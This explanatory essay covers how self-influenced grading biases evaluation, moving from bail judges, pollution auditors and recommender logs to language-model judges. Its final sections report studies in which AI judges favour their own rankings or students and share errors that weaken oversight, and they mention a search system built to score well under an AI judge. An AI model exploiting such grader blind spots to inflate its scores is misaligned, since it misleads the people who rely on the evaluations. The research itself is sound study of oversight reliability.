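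The remedy is to compute a judge's leniency for each defendant from that judge's other cases. Because courts see different defendants and assignment is random only within a court, researchers also subtract the court's average release rate from the judge's. But if that average includes the defendant's own case, a release raises it slightly and makes the judge look stricter than the rest of the court. The estimator that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend leaves the defendant's decision out of both rates. When they used it to re-examine the effect of patents on start-ups, they confirmed that a patent leads to more patents later, though the size and precision of the estimates changed.

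Leaving out a case removes only the circularity in the arithmetic. The judge must also affect the outcome only through the decision. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give the example of patent examiners, who might offer companies useful advice as well as rule on their applications. Chen and colleagues argue that this condition holds automatically for selective labels, since release and the defendant's true risk fully determine the recorded outcome, but this is true only if release means the same thing under every judge. If lenient judges add close supervision, for example, their defendants may reoffend less than if a strict judge had released them without it.

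Researchers can test some of these assumptions, but the result can depend on whether they pool the cases. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) re-examines bail records from Philadelphia, which an earlier study had used to estimate that detention before trial makes a conviction 13% more likely. The test found no sign that the assumptions were wrong when all cases were pooled, but it rejected them for three of the four types of offence it examined separately. A judge who is lenient overall may be strict about one type of crime, so passing the test on pooled data is only weak evidence that the assumptions hold.

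### When the judge knows more than the records

Some courts have no random assignment, and their judges act on unrecorded information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that, even then, one can sometimes prove that one prediction rule is better than another. Suppose an existing algorithm predicts which defendants would reoffend, and someone proposes a replacement. Judges released 600 of 1,000 past defendants, so the outcomes of the other 400 are unknown.

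Liu and colleagues prove that an analyst needs to check only one possible set of outcomes for those 400, the one in which the existing algorithm is right about all of them. No other set is as unfavourable to the replacement, so if the replacement makes fewer mistakes in that case, it makes fewer whatever the true outcomes are.

Suppose the existing algorithm is wrong about 150 of the released defendants and the replacement is wrong about 100. If they disagree about 30 of the detained defendants, the worst case for the replacement adds 30 mistakes to its total and none to the existing algorithm's. The replacement still makes fewer mistakes, 130 compared with 150. If they disagree about 80, the worst case is 180 compared with 150, and we can't tell from the data which algorithm is better.

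The analyst can safely fill in missing grades with the existing rule's own decisions here, because the circularity favours the existing rule and the analyst is trying to show that the replacement is better. Normally this would be the most circular choice an analyst could make. The same calculation could never show that the existing rule is good. If the replacement does not do better, the result shows only that the existing rule would do at least as well under some set of outcomes, which may not be the true one.

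Liu and colleagues' full result is more demanding than the example because the replacement has to be more accurate for each of two groups, such as two races, without widening the difference in how often the groups get a given decision. The method also needs released defendants of every recorded type, including some who reoffended and some who didn't. They haven't yet applied it to real cases.

### Pollution auditors whom the plant can't pick

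In all these examples, somebody chooses whom to insure, lend to or release, or people choose for themselves. A different problem arises when the party under inspection chooses its own grader. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories have to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant used to hire and pay its own auditor. Safeguards included a limit of three consecutive years with the same audit firm and the threat that dishonest auditors would lose their licence. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than it would cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

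Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's regulator. For two years, they changed the rules for a random half of 473 plants. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor it couldn't dismiss. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these back-checks earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

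Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system, without warning their auditors, so there was an independent measurement to compare with each audit. These are the shares of readings for soot and dust that fell just below the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it):

| | Auditor's readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that picked their auditor | 73% | 19% |
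| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of these readings as over the limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. Many auditors had apparently invented numbers just under the limit. The reform greatly reduced this but didn't end it.

Across all pollutants, the results were as follows. Standard deviations (sd) refer to the spread of the back-check readings.

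| Outcome | Under the old system | Change under the reform | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | −23 points | 4 |
| Auditor's reading minus back-check | −0.30 sd | +0.21 sd | 0.07 |
| The same, comparing each audit firm with itself | −0.30 sd | +0.15 sd | 0.10 |
| Plants' actual pollution about six months later | | −0.21 sd | 0.10 |
| Readings that were truly within the limit | 57% | +3 points | 3 |

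The reform did not merely attract more honest audit firms, because firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported differently under each. In the full set of audit reports, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely (standard error 2) to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. The comparison with back-checks, which uses far fewer readings, finds an effect in the same direction but isn't statistically significant on its own. Dishonesty here depended more on who hired and checked the auditors than on which firm did the audit. A company that lets the developers of its AI system choose the reviewers, and replace any who grade harshly, could expect a similar problem even with reviewers who are honest elsewhere.

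The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on the reports. Part of it comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.06. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts but were still over the limit, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. These plants had the most to lose from an honest audit because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

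The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the treated half got all of it. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations (standard error 0.09) when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but auditors' pay changed for all treated plants at once, so something else that happened at the same time could explain the rise. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win customers if auditors were back-checked but not randomly assigned. The researchers also caution that two years may be too short to see the reform's weaknesses, since the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

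## Audits of recommender systems

The factories in Gujarat got flattering audits because they hired the auditors, but a recommender system, such as the software that orders a video app or a social media feed, can influence its own grades without any dishonesty. It decides what people see, people can click only on what they see, and the company then uses those clicks to judge the system. The company has no outcomes for the items the system left out, just as a court never learns what detained defendants would have done if released.

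### A recommender graded on its own logs

Suppose a video service puts one film at the top of each visitor's screen. The current system shows a thriller to 900 of 1,000 visitors and a documentary to the other 100, whom it picks at random. Its engineers are considering a rival system that would show everyone the documentary. A common test counts how many of the logged clicks were on the film each system ranks first.

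| | Thriller (current system) | Documentary (rival) |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who saw it | 900 | 100 |
| Visitors who clicked on it | 270 | 50 |
| Share of logged clicks that it matches | 84% | 16% |
| Clicks if all 1,000 visitors had seen it | 300 | 500 |

The current system easily wins the test, although the rival would get 500 clicks from the same visitors, compared with the current system's 320. Testing on held-out clicks wouldn't help, because the current system influenced those too. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) argue in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* that such a test measures how closely a new system mimics the old one rather than how well it serves users.

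The advantage can also grow over time. In *Study of a bias in the offline evaluation of a recommendation algorithm*, De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2015) examined Viadeo, a professional social network that suggested skills for users to add to their profiles. They made one list of the five skills Viadeo recommended most during two campaigns and another of five common skills it never recommended in that period. They scored each list by hiding one skill from a user's profile and checking whether the list contained it. After the campaigns, the first list scored over 25% higher than before and the second scored 33% lower, though neither list had changed.

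The test credited the first list with skills that users had added because Viadeo suggested them. Accepting a suggestion took little effort, but many users who did so presumably had the skill, so the new profiles weren't necessarily less accurate. De Myttenaere and colleagues warn of a "winner take all" effect, in which the system a company adopts first will probably keep looking best, even if a fair test would rank it lower.

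### Showing some items at random

The most direct remedy is to show people some items regardless of what the system predicts. Yahoo's internet radio service, LaunchCast, provided an early example in 2006. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) analysed ratings from 5,400 listeners who each rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer for the random songs than for songs from the same set that these listeners had already rated while using the service.

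About 1,700 of the study's ratings were for songs that the same person had rated before, and the two ratings agreed well, which suggests that listeners weren't simply harsher in the study than at home. The difference came mostly from which songs people heard and which they chose to rate. About 65% of listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. When asked about songs they loved, 94% said they rated them "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Marlin and colleagues estimate that the service had recorded ratings for 22.5% of the songs that a listener would give five stars, but only 1.4% of those that the listener would give one star.

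A standard model trained on the self-chosen ratings missed the ratings of random songs by 1.21 stars on average. When the researchers built the estimated chances of rating into the model, the error fell to 0.71. They estimated those chances with the help of random ratings from only 400 other listeners, so a small random sample can correct a much larger biased one. The model did considerably worse when it learned the chances itself.

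A test on ratings of items that users chose themselves can completely miss a model's errors on the items they didn't rate. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, imagine a service that records only five-star ratings. A model trained on them will predict five stars for everything and make no errors on held-out ratings from the same service. If everybody would give the unrated items one star, the model's predictions for those items are as wrong as possible.

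The LaunchCast data also contain a real case like the thriller and the documentary. Jadidinejad and colleagues trained two standard recommenders, BPR and MF, on ratings of songs that users had chosen themselves. They scored each recommender from 0 to 1 on how near the top it ranked the songs people liked.

| Ratings in the test | BPR | MF |
|---|---|---|
| Self-chosen, all songs | 0.270 | 0.266 |
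| Self-chosen, the five most-rated songs | 0.622 | 0.330 |
| Self-chosen, the other 995 songs | 0.218 | 0.250 |
| Randomly assigned songs | 0.169 | 0.172 |

BPR won the ordinary test because of five songs that supplied 8% of the ratings. MF did better on the other songs and on randomly chosen songs. Its lead on the randomly chosen songs was statistically significant but tiny, so a service that picked BPR would have lost little in this case.

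Companies can collect random data on a much larger scale. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. For about two weeks, the app sometimes replaced one video in the lists it recommended to users in the experiment with a random video. The users, who acted as graders, didn't know which videos were random, so this knowledge couldn't influence their reactions. The final data set contains 1,186,059 random insertions for 27,285 users and records clicks, likes, viewing time and nine other reactions.

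The random insertions came from a pool of 7,583 videos that remained after the researchers removed advertisements and other spam, whereas the app's ordinary recommendations in the data cover 32 million videos. The experiment can show how a system performs on the small pool, but results may differ on the larger one. The researchers also dropped users who had seen fewer than ten random videos, so those who remained were probably heavier users of the app.

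Random exposure also has drawbacks, because most random items are worse than what the system would have shown. De Myttenaere and colleagues mention that it could harm a company's business and public image. Marlin and colleagues caution that, because people dislike most random songs, a test with ten per listener may mainly measure how well a system tells bad songs from slightly worse ones. A company that grades supplier reports would have the same difficulty if nearly all its randomly chosen reports were poor, and it would need a larger random sample to learn anything about the good ones.

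### Weighting by the chance of being shown

A company that has recorded how likely its system was to show each item can learn more from its ordinary logs. In the film example, the system showed the documentary to 100 visitors and half of them clicked. The engineers could have estimated its appeal from that click rate alone, but only because the system picked the visitors at random. Real systems show documentaries to people who seem likely to enjoy them.

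Suppose 500 of the visitors are documentary fans, 80% of whom would click, and only 20% of the other 500 would. If everyone saw the documentary, it would get 500 clicks, as before. The system has an 18% chance of showing it to each fan and a 2% chance of showing it to each of the others. On average, 90 fans and 10 others see it, and 72 fans and 2 others click. The click rate is 74%, far above the 50% it would be if everyone saw the documentary.

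Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each outcome by its propensity, which is the probability that the system would show that item to that person. For n visitors, the formula is:

estimated click rate of the rival = (1/n) · Σ mᵢyᵢ/pᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if visitor i clicked, pᵢ is the propensity of the film the visitor saw, and mᵢ is 1 if the rival would have shown the same film. Otherwise, yᵢ and mᵢ are each 0. In the example, the documentary's estimated total is 72/0.18 + 2/0.02 = 400 + 100 = 500 clicks, which is correct. Each fan who clicked counts as about 5.6 fans, and each of the others who clicked counts as 50 people.

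The large weights also make the estimate imprecise. One more click from the second group would raise it by 50. The estimate's standard error is 83 clicks, compared with 13 if all 1,000 visitors had seen the documentary. If the system showed the film to the second group with a probability of only 0.2%, about 82% of the time nobody in that group would click, and the estimate would miss all 100 of their potential clicks. Otherwise, each click would count as 500. The method is still right on average, but a company with one set of logs gets only one estimate, which could be far off. If the probability is zero, no weight can recover the missing outcomes.

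The probabilities are often unknown as well. Jadidinejad and colleagues ranked 104 recommenders using ratings of items that users chose themselves, then compared each ranking with one based on ratings of randomly assigned items. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. One of the data sets comes from an experiment in which 290 people rated coats.

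| Method | LaunchCast songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out ratings | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Separate scores for popular and other items, then a weighted average | 0.71 | 0.28 |

Weighting gave no statistically significant improvement. This result doesn't show how well the method can work, because neither data set records how likely the system was to show each item. The researchers had to guess these probabilities (propensities) from the number of ratings each item had, using the same value for every user. Grouping items by popularity is less sensitive to errors in those guesses and did better, but its ranking of recommenders for coats still agreed only weakly with the ranking based on randomly assigned items. A company that builds its own selection metric can avoid guessing by having its system choose partly at random and record the probability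 of each choice.

### Asking people what they want to see

Random exposure and weighting correct for what people had a chance to click on, but not for clicks being a poor sign of what people value. If a feed is full of infuriating posts because people respond to them, those posts will still score highest in a random sample graded by clicks. A third approach therefore grades the system by a measure it doesn't optimise.

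The measure used for grading can be another kind of user behaviour. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (Khatami, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) examines a recommender with a daily limit on notifications per user, which favours events early in the day. Clicks on the notifications were skewed in the same way. Users could also save items they had found through other channels, so saves depended less on the notifications. But saves were too rare to train or evaluate the system on, which is a common drawback of better measures.

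Asking people directly provides a grade for every item. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this for Twitter, now called X, in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. A browser extension covered the screen during collection so that participants couldn't see the tweets in their usual order.

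Participants then answered questions about all the tweets from both sets, mixed together in random order. They rated how angry, anxious, happy or sad the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. They also said whether it was political and, if so, which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it changed their view of people on the left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, answering "yes", "indifferent" or "no". Participants completed 1,730 surveys in total, with some taking part up to four times.

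These are the differences between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations of users' average answers about the recent tweets:

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. The tweets the algorithm chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24 each), and they made readers feel worse about those opponents (−0.17). But readers felt slightly happier after reading them (0.12).

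Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did. It was a clear success by that measure, but judged by what people said they wanted, it was barely better than showing the latest tweets, and for political tweets it was worse. The political result looks like adverse selection, although the latest tweets aren't a random sample of everything the algorithm could have picked. They over-represent accounts that post often and leave out accounts that the user doesn't follow.

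Two other features of the design make the differences look smaller. In the supplement to their 2023 preprint, Milli and colleagues report that an average of 2.35 of the ten tweets were in both sets, which pulls every difference towards zero. The algorithm had also influenced the comparison group, because people tend to follow accounts that it has shown them. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, so the averages may not hold for all users.

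### Feeds and the values people hold

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used a different grade. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. A language model then labelled the values expressed by the posts in their feeds. For posts from accounts that each person followed, the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed. This compares the chosen posts with the pool they came from, a pool that Milli's chronological baseline only approximates.

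Users' stated values correlated positively with the values in posts from accounts they followed (average rank correlation 0.30), but weakly and negatively with the values that X's algorithm amplified (−0.15). The negative correlation was mainly among Democrats (−0.23). Among Republicans, the correlation was −0.04, and slightly positive in a replication.

Replies may be part of the reason. The posts that people liked or reposted tended to match their values (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41), while the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but in code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply had up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to argue, the algorithm will count their objections as interest and show them more posts they object to. Epstein and colleagues say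 that this explanation still needs a causal test. Their data on individual engagement are also limited to 961 labelled events from 149 people.

Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, a news article about the study, goes further and says that users engage more with content they disagree with. Only the figures for replies support this claim at all, and those for likes and reposts are evidence against it.

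### When a separate grade is wrong

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not predict behaviour, and that participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear. Some of these errors would cancel because each person graded both sets of tweets, but errors caused by embarrassment might not. If people enjoy angry political tweets but don't like to admit it, they will underrate the tweets that the algorithm favours. Like the earlier grader who disliked long reports, they could then make selection look adverse when it isn't, which could account for some of the −0.18.

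Some evidence suggests that the answers mean more than that. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on seven large platforms, who agreed that using surveys about individual posts in the ranking can make users more likely to stay. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually want with ones based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to use the service again. Selecting by a survey about enjoyment would therefore have led to a different choice than selecting by a survey about time well spent, even though neither measure is a click.

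Even sincere answers can be a bad basis for ranking. Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets that each person had graded and built a third timeline from the ten that the person most wanted to see. This timeline was bound to do well on the question used to build it, so its results on the other measures are more interesting. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's timeline, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common in both timelines. Milli and colleagues conclude that ranking by stated preferences might reinforce what people already believe and create an echo chamber.

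The pool had only twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so it may have included few civil tweets from the other side. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side. Epstein similarly worries that a browser extension the Stanford team built to rerank feeds by users' values could end up echoing personal tastes.

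The values in Epstein's study are an even less direct measure of what participants thought of the feed, because nobody asked them whether they wanted the posts. Someone who values caring may not want to read about it, and may follow the news because it covers things they oppose. A feed could therefore correlate negatively with its users' stated values even if they are happy with it.

A feed may also change the opinions of the users who grade it. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises an experiment with nearly 5,000 users, in which turning on the algorithmic feed appeared to shift political opinions towards conservative views. The effect persisted after users returned to a chronological feed. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found no significant effect on polarisation within three months, so the feed's influence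 may depend on the platform. Where it occurs, a survey of users after a year on a feed partly measures tastes that the feed produced.

A grader that is separate from the chooser must also be valid, meaning its grades track the target quality. In the supplier example, the company could ask its managers whether they want more reports like the one they received, without showing the AI system their answers. But managers who have already decided to sign the contract may prefer reports that agree with them, so the company would have to check whether the reports managers like also turn out to be right about the supplier.

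## Tests of AI graders on systems related to them

Managers' time is expensive, so the supplier company might use an AI judge to grade its reports instead. But a language model also wrote and picked those reports. The judge could be that same model, one of the two could have been trained on the other's output, or they could be similar models. Researchers have tested AI judges in all three cases.

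### A judge that grades its own ranking

UMBRELA is an open-source tool that uses a language model to rate how relevant a passage is to a query, on a four-point scale. It reproduces a method Microsoft uses for its Bing search engine. In 2024, both UMBRELA and human assessors graded entries at TREC, where the US standards agency NIST evaluates search systems each year. The entries came from a track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents and writes an answer from them.

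Dietz and colleagues took the 60 best sets of search results and re-sorted the documents in each by UMBRELA's grade, using the original order to break ties. They scored the rankings with NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. According to the human assessors, re-sorting improved the rankings, so UMBRELA was good at the choosing role in a selection metric.

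UMBRELA was a much worse grader of entries it had re-sorted itself. On the original entries, UMBRELA and the human assessors disagreed about which system was better in 8% of pairs (a Kendall's τ of 0.84). After the re-sorting, they disagreed about 18% of pairs (0.63), and among the top 20 systems they disagreed about 28% (0.44). Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA, which suggests almost no room for improvement, but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human grades.

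Because UMBRELA set the order of a re-sorted list, the list can lose points in UMBRELA's grading only if it lacks documents that UMBRELA rates highly. Circularity doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.95 and 0.70, since UMBRELA also tends to grade more leniently than people. It may not explain all of the extra disagreement either, because re-sorting everything by one signal makes the systems more alike, and any imperfect grader will disagree with people more often about systems that are nearly equal. Grading the re-sorted lists with an unrelated judge of similar accuracy would separate these effects. Either way, a developer couldn't rely on UMBRELA's scores to find the best of the re-sorted systems.

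The re-sorting was a simulation, but the competition also had a real entry built to do well under UMBRELA. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) report in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* that it came 5th by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by human grades.

### Rankings made from human grades

Balog and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, also ran their own experiment to find out whether AI judges favour rankings by language models in general. They used 97 queries from TREC's 2019 and 2020 evaluations, for which people had already graded many passages. For each query, they retrieved 100 passages with BM25, the keyword formula, and had several language models reorder them. For comparison, they made "oracle" rankings by sorting the same passages by their human grades, then spoiled some of these by swapping good passages with bad ones. These are some of the NDCG scores for 2019:

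| Ranking | Human grades | Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a language model trained to rank | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Oracle with one swap (third-best and third-worst passages) | 0.824 | 0.827 |
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |

Both oracles score higher than the language models when humans grade, but lower when Gemini grades. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias towards rankings by language models.

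The human column is also circular. The perfect oracle sorts passages by the same human grades that determine its score, so no other order of those passages could beat it. If the assessors made mistakes, the oracle repeats them and its score counts them as correct. A second group of people would probably also have given the oracle a lower score, and without their grades it is hard to tell how much of the reversal comes from bias in the AI judge.

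BM25 provides a fairer comparison because it uses neither human grades nor a language model. The Gemini ranking leads BM25 by 0.241 under human grades and 0.235 under Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades. The AI judge therefore didn't inflate the language model's lead, although a score of 0.947 left little room to do so.

The data contain better evidence that a model favours its own ranking. Two of the rankings came from the same method, which repeatedly asks a model which of two passages is more relevant. One used Gemini 1.5 Flash and the other used FLAN-UL2, an open model. This is how far the Gemini version was ahead:

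| Grader | 2019 queries | 2020 queries |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.013 | −0.019 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | +0.014 | +0.020 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.019 | +0.016 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, which made the ranking | +0.047 | +0.028 |

In both years, the largest lead came from the grades of the model that had made the ranking. Human grades showed no significant difference between the two versions, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades put the Gemini version significantly ahead in both years. The differences are small and come from about 50 queries a year, so they are suggestive rather than conclusive.

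Balog and colleagues found no such favouritism towards AI-written text. They took 4,000 query-passage pairs from a collection that predates modern AI writing tools and had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite every passage. Gemini 1.5 Pro then graded both versions. The rewritten passages didn't get higher grades, and slightly more of them got low ones. Substituting them for the originals in the perfect oracle's rankings changed its score from 0.883 to 0.868 in 2019 and from 0.818 to 0.825 in 2020, and neither change was significant. The test covered only one pairing of writer and judge, and the judge graded relevance, which depends little on style. Style can matter more when a judge has to choose the better of two answers.

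### When the judge taught the system

Companies often train a small model on answers written by a large one, then use the large model to judge the result. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether such a judge favours its own student. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, so the three students differed only in their teacher. The teachers then compared the students' answers to 1,305 questions from two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

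Let W(i, i) be the share of comparisons that student i wins when its own teacher judges, and W(i, j) the share it wins when the other student's teacher judges. If A is the average of the two, then:

student i's excess = (W(i, i) − A) / A

The preference leakage score is the average of the two students' excesses. A student's excess is the percentage by which its win rate with its own teacher exceeds its average win rate across both teachers. If each teacher prefers its own student by 60 to 40, each student's average is 50% and the score is 20%. One student being better doesn't by itself make the score positive, because both teachers judge the same answers and would both prefer the better student's.

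Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers. They used two students built on the small model Mistral 7B, one trained on answers from GPT-4o and the other on answers from Gemini. The last column converts each score into the split it would imply if the two students were equally good.

| Relation of the answer-writing model to the judge | Score | Split in favour of the related student |
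|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62 to 38 |
| Student of the judge, answering the prompts it was trained on | 19.3% | 60 to 40 |
| Student of the judge, answering new prompts | 22.3% | 61 to 39 |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% | 54 to 46 |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% | 51 to 49 |

In the second and third rows, the judge's preferences passed to the final student through another model's answers with little loss. A company that buys a model may be unable to discover such a connection, because most developers don't publish their training data. The low score in the last row is harder to interpret. The judges in that test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker, and a judge that often guesses will split its votes evenly whether or not it is related to a student.

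The score also misses any preference that both judges share, because it compares the judges with each other and not with people. It was high when Gemini was paired with either GPT-4o or Llama, but close to zero when GPT-4o was paired with Llama (−0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students). Perhaps only Gemini favoured its own student. Or GPT-4o and Llama may have such similar preferences that each rated the other's student as highly as its own, in which case neither would be an independent grader for the other.

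Hiding the author's name wouldn't have helped. The judges recognised their own students' answers about as often as by guessing. Yet a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the teachers had left traces in the answers. Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the answers to remove traces of style while keeping the content. This reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting worked almost as well, but changing individual words had less effect.

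The score also depended on how the student learned. It was 23.6% when students imitated their teacher's answers, 5.2% when they learned from their teacher's preferences between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when the prompt included a few of the teacher's answers, without any training. Judges favoured their students least on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

### Models that make the same mistakes

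Questions with a definite answer have their own problem, since a judge that believes something false will accept it from others. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far this depends on the similarity of the two models. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so their measure counts only agreement beyond that:

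κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both would be right 49% of the time and they would pick the same wrong option 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 / 3), for an expected agreement of 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option rather than just its top choice, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

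Goel and colleagues asked models 8,707 exam questions in two formats. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. In the other format, the models answered in their own words, and the judges marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key. Across nine judges and 39 models, a judge tended to pass more answers from models more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84.

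Models similar to the judge could deserve much of their higher scores, because weaker models are less similar to a capable judge and also give more wrong answers. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations between similarity and score were between 0.35 and 0.65, and all were statistically significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B had been right less often on the multiple-choice version (41% against 51%). Some of the remaining correlation may still reflect quality, because multiple-choice accuracy only approximates the quality of a model's free-form answers.

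As the models became more capable, their mistakes also became more similar. If that trend continues, a company that switches to a better judge will get fewer grading errors, but a larger share of them may be errors its own system also makes.

### Favouritism or a hard question?

Many studies have reported that AI judges prefer their own answers. To rule out cases where the judge's answer was better, careful studies count only the questions that the judge got wrong and a rival got right. If the judge still votes for its own answer on one of these questions, the vote counts as harmful self-preference.

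In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues pointed out a confound in this method. The method deliberately uses questions that the judge couldn't answer correctly, so the judge may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right. A judge that guesses at random will pick its own wrong answer half the time without favouring itself.

Their remedy, the Evaluator Quality Baseline, replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asks the judge to vote again:

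self-preference = probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for another model's wrong answer

If a judge prefers its own wrong answer to the right one 50% of the time and another model's wrong answer 45% of the time, only the 5-point difference is self-preference. The table gives four of the results, in percentage points.

| Judge and task | Before the correction | After |
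|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some judges, like GPT-4 on summaries, were harder on their own bad answers than on other models', which raises the average reduction. But several of the larger models still favoured their own wrong answers by 10 to 23 points.

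The correction assumes that two wrong answers to a question are equally tempting, although one may be much more persuasive. When the researchers restricted the test to other models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were similar but less precise. For tasks without a definite answer, such as summaries, other AI models decided which answer was worse, so the results depend on those models' judgment.

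This confound is a bigger problem for Goel's results than for the preference leakage scores. In Goel's results, a judge may pass a similar model's answers because neither model knows the subject. A judge that guesses between two students will divide its votes evenly, which would lower a preference leakage score.

The correction helps explain an error in a selection metric but doesn't remove it, since a model that misses a false claim when choosing a report will probably miss it again when grading. The remedy depends on the cause of the error. If the judge favours its own work, another model of similar ability would be a better grader, but if the subject is too hard for the judge, that model may fail on the same reports.

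### How many votes a panel really has

A company might try to avoid one judge's quirks by asking several. The benefit depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose there are n judges, each judge's error has variance v, and any two judges' errors correlate at ρ. The variance of their average error is then v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With independent judges it would be v/n, so the panel is as precise as this number of independent judges:

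n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

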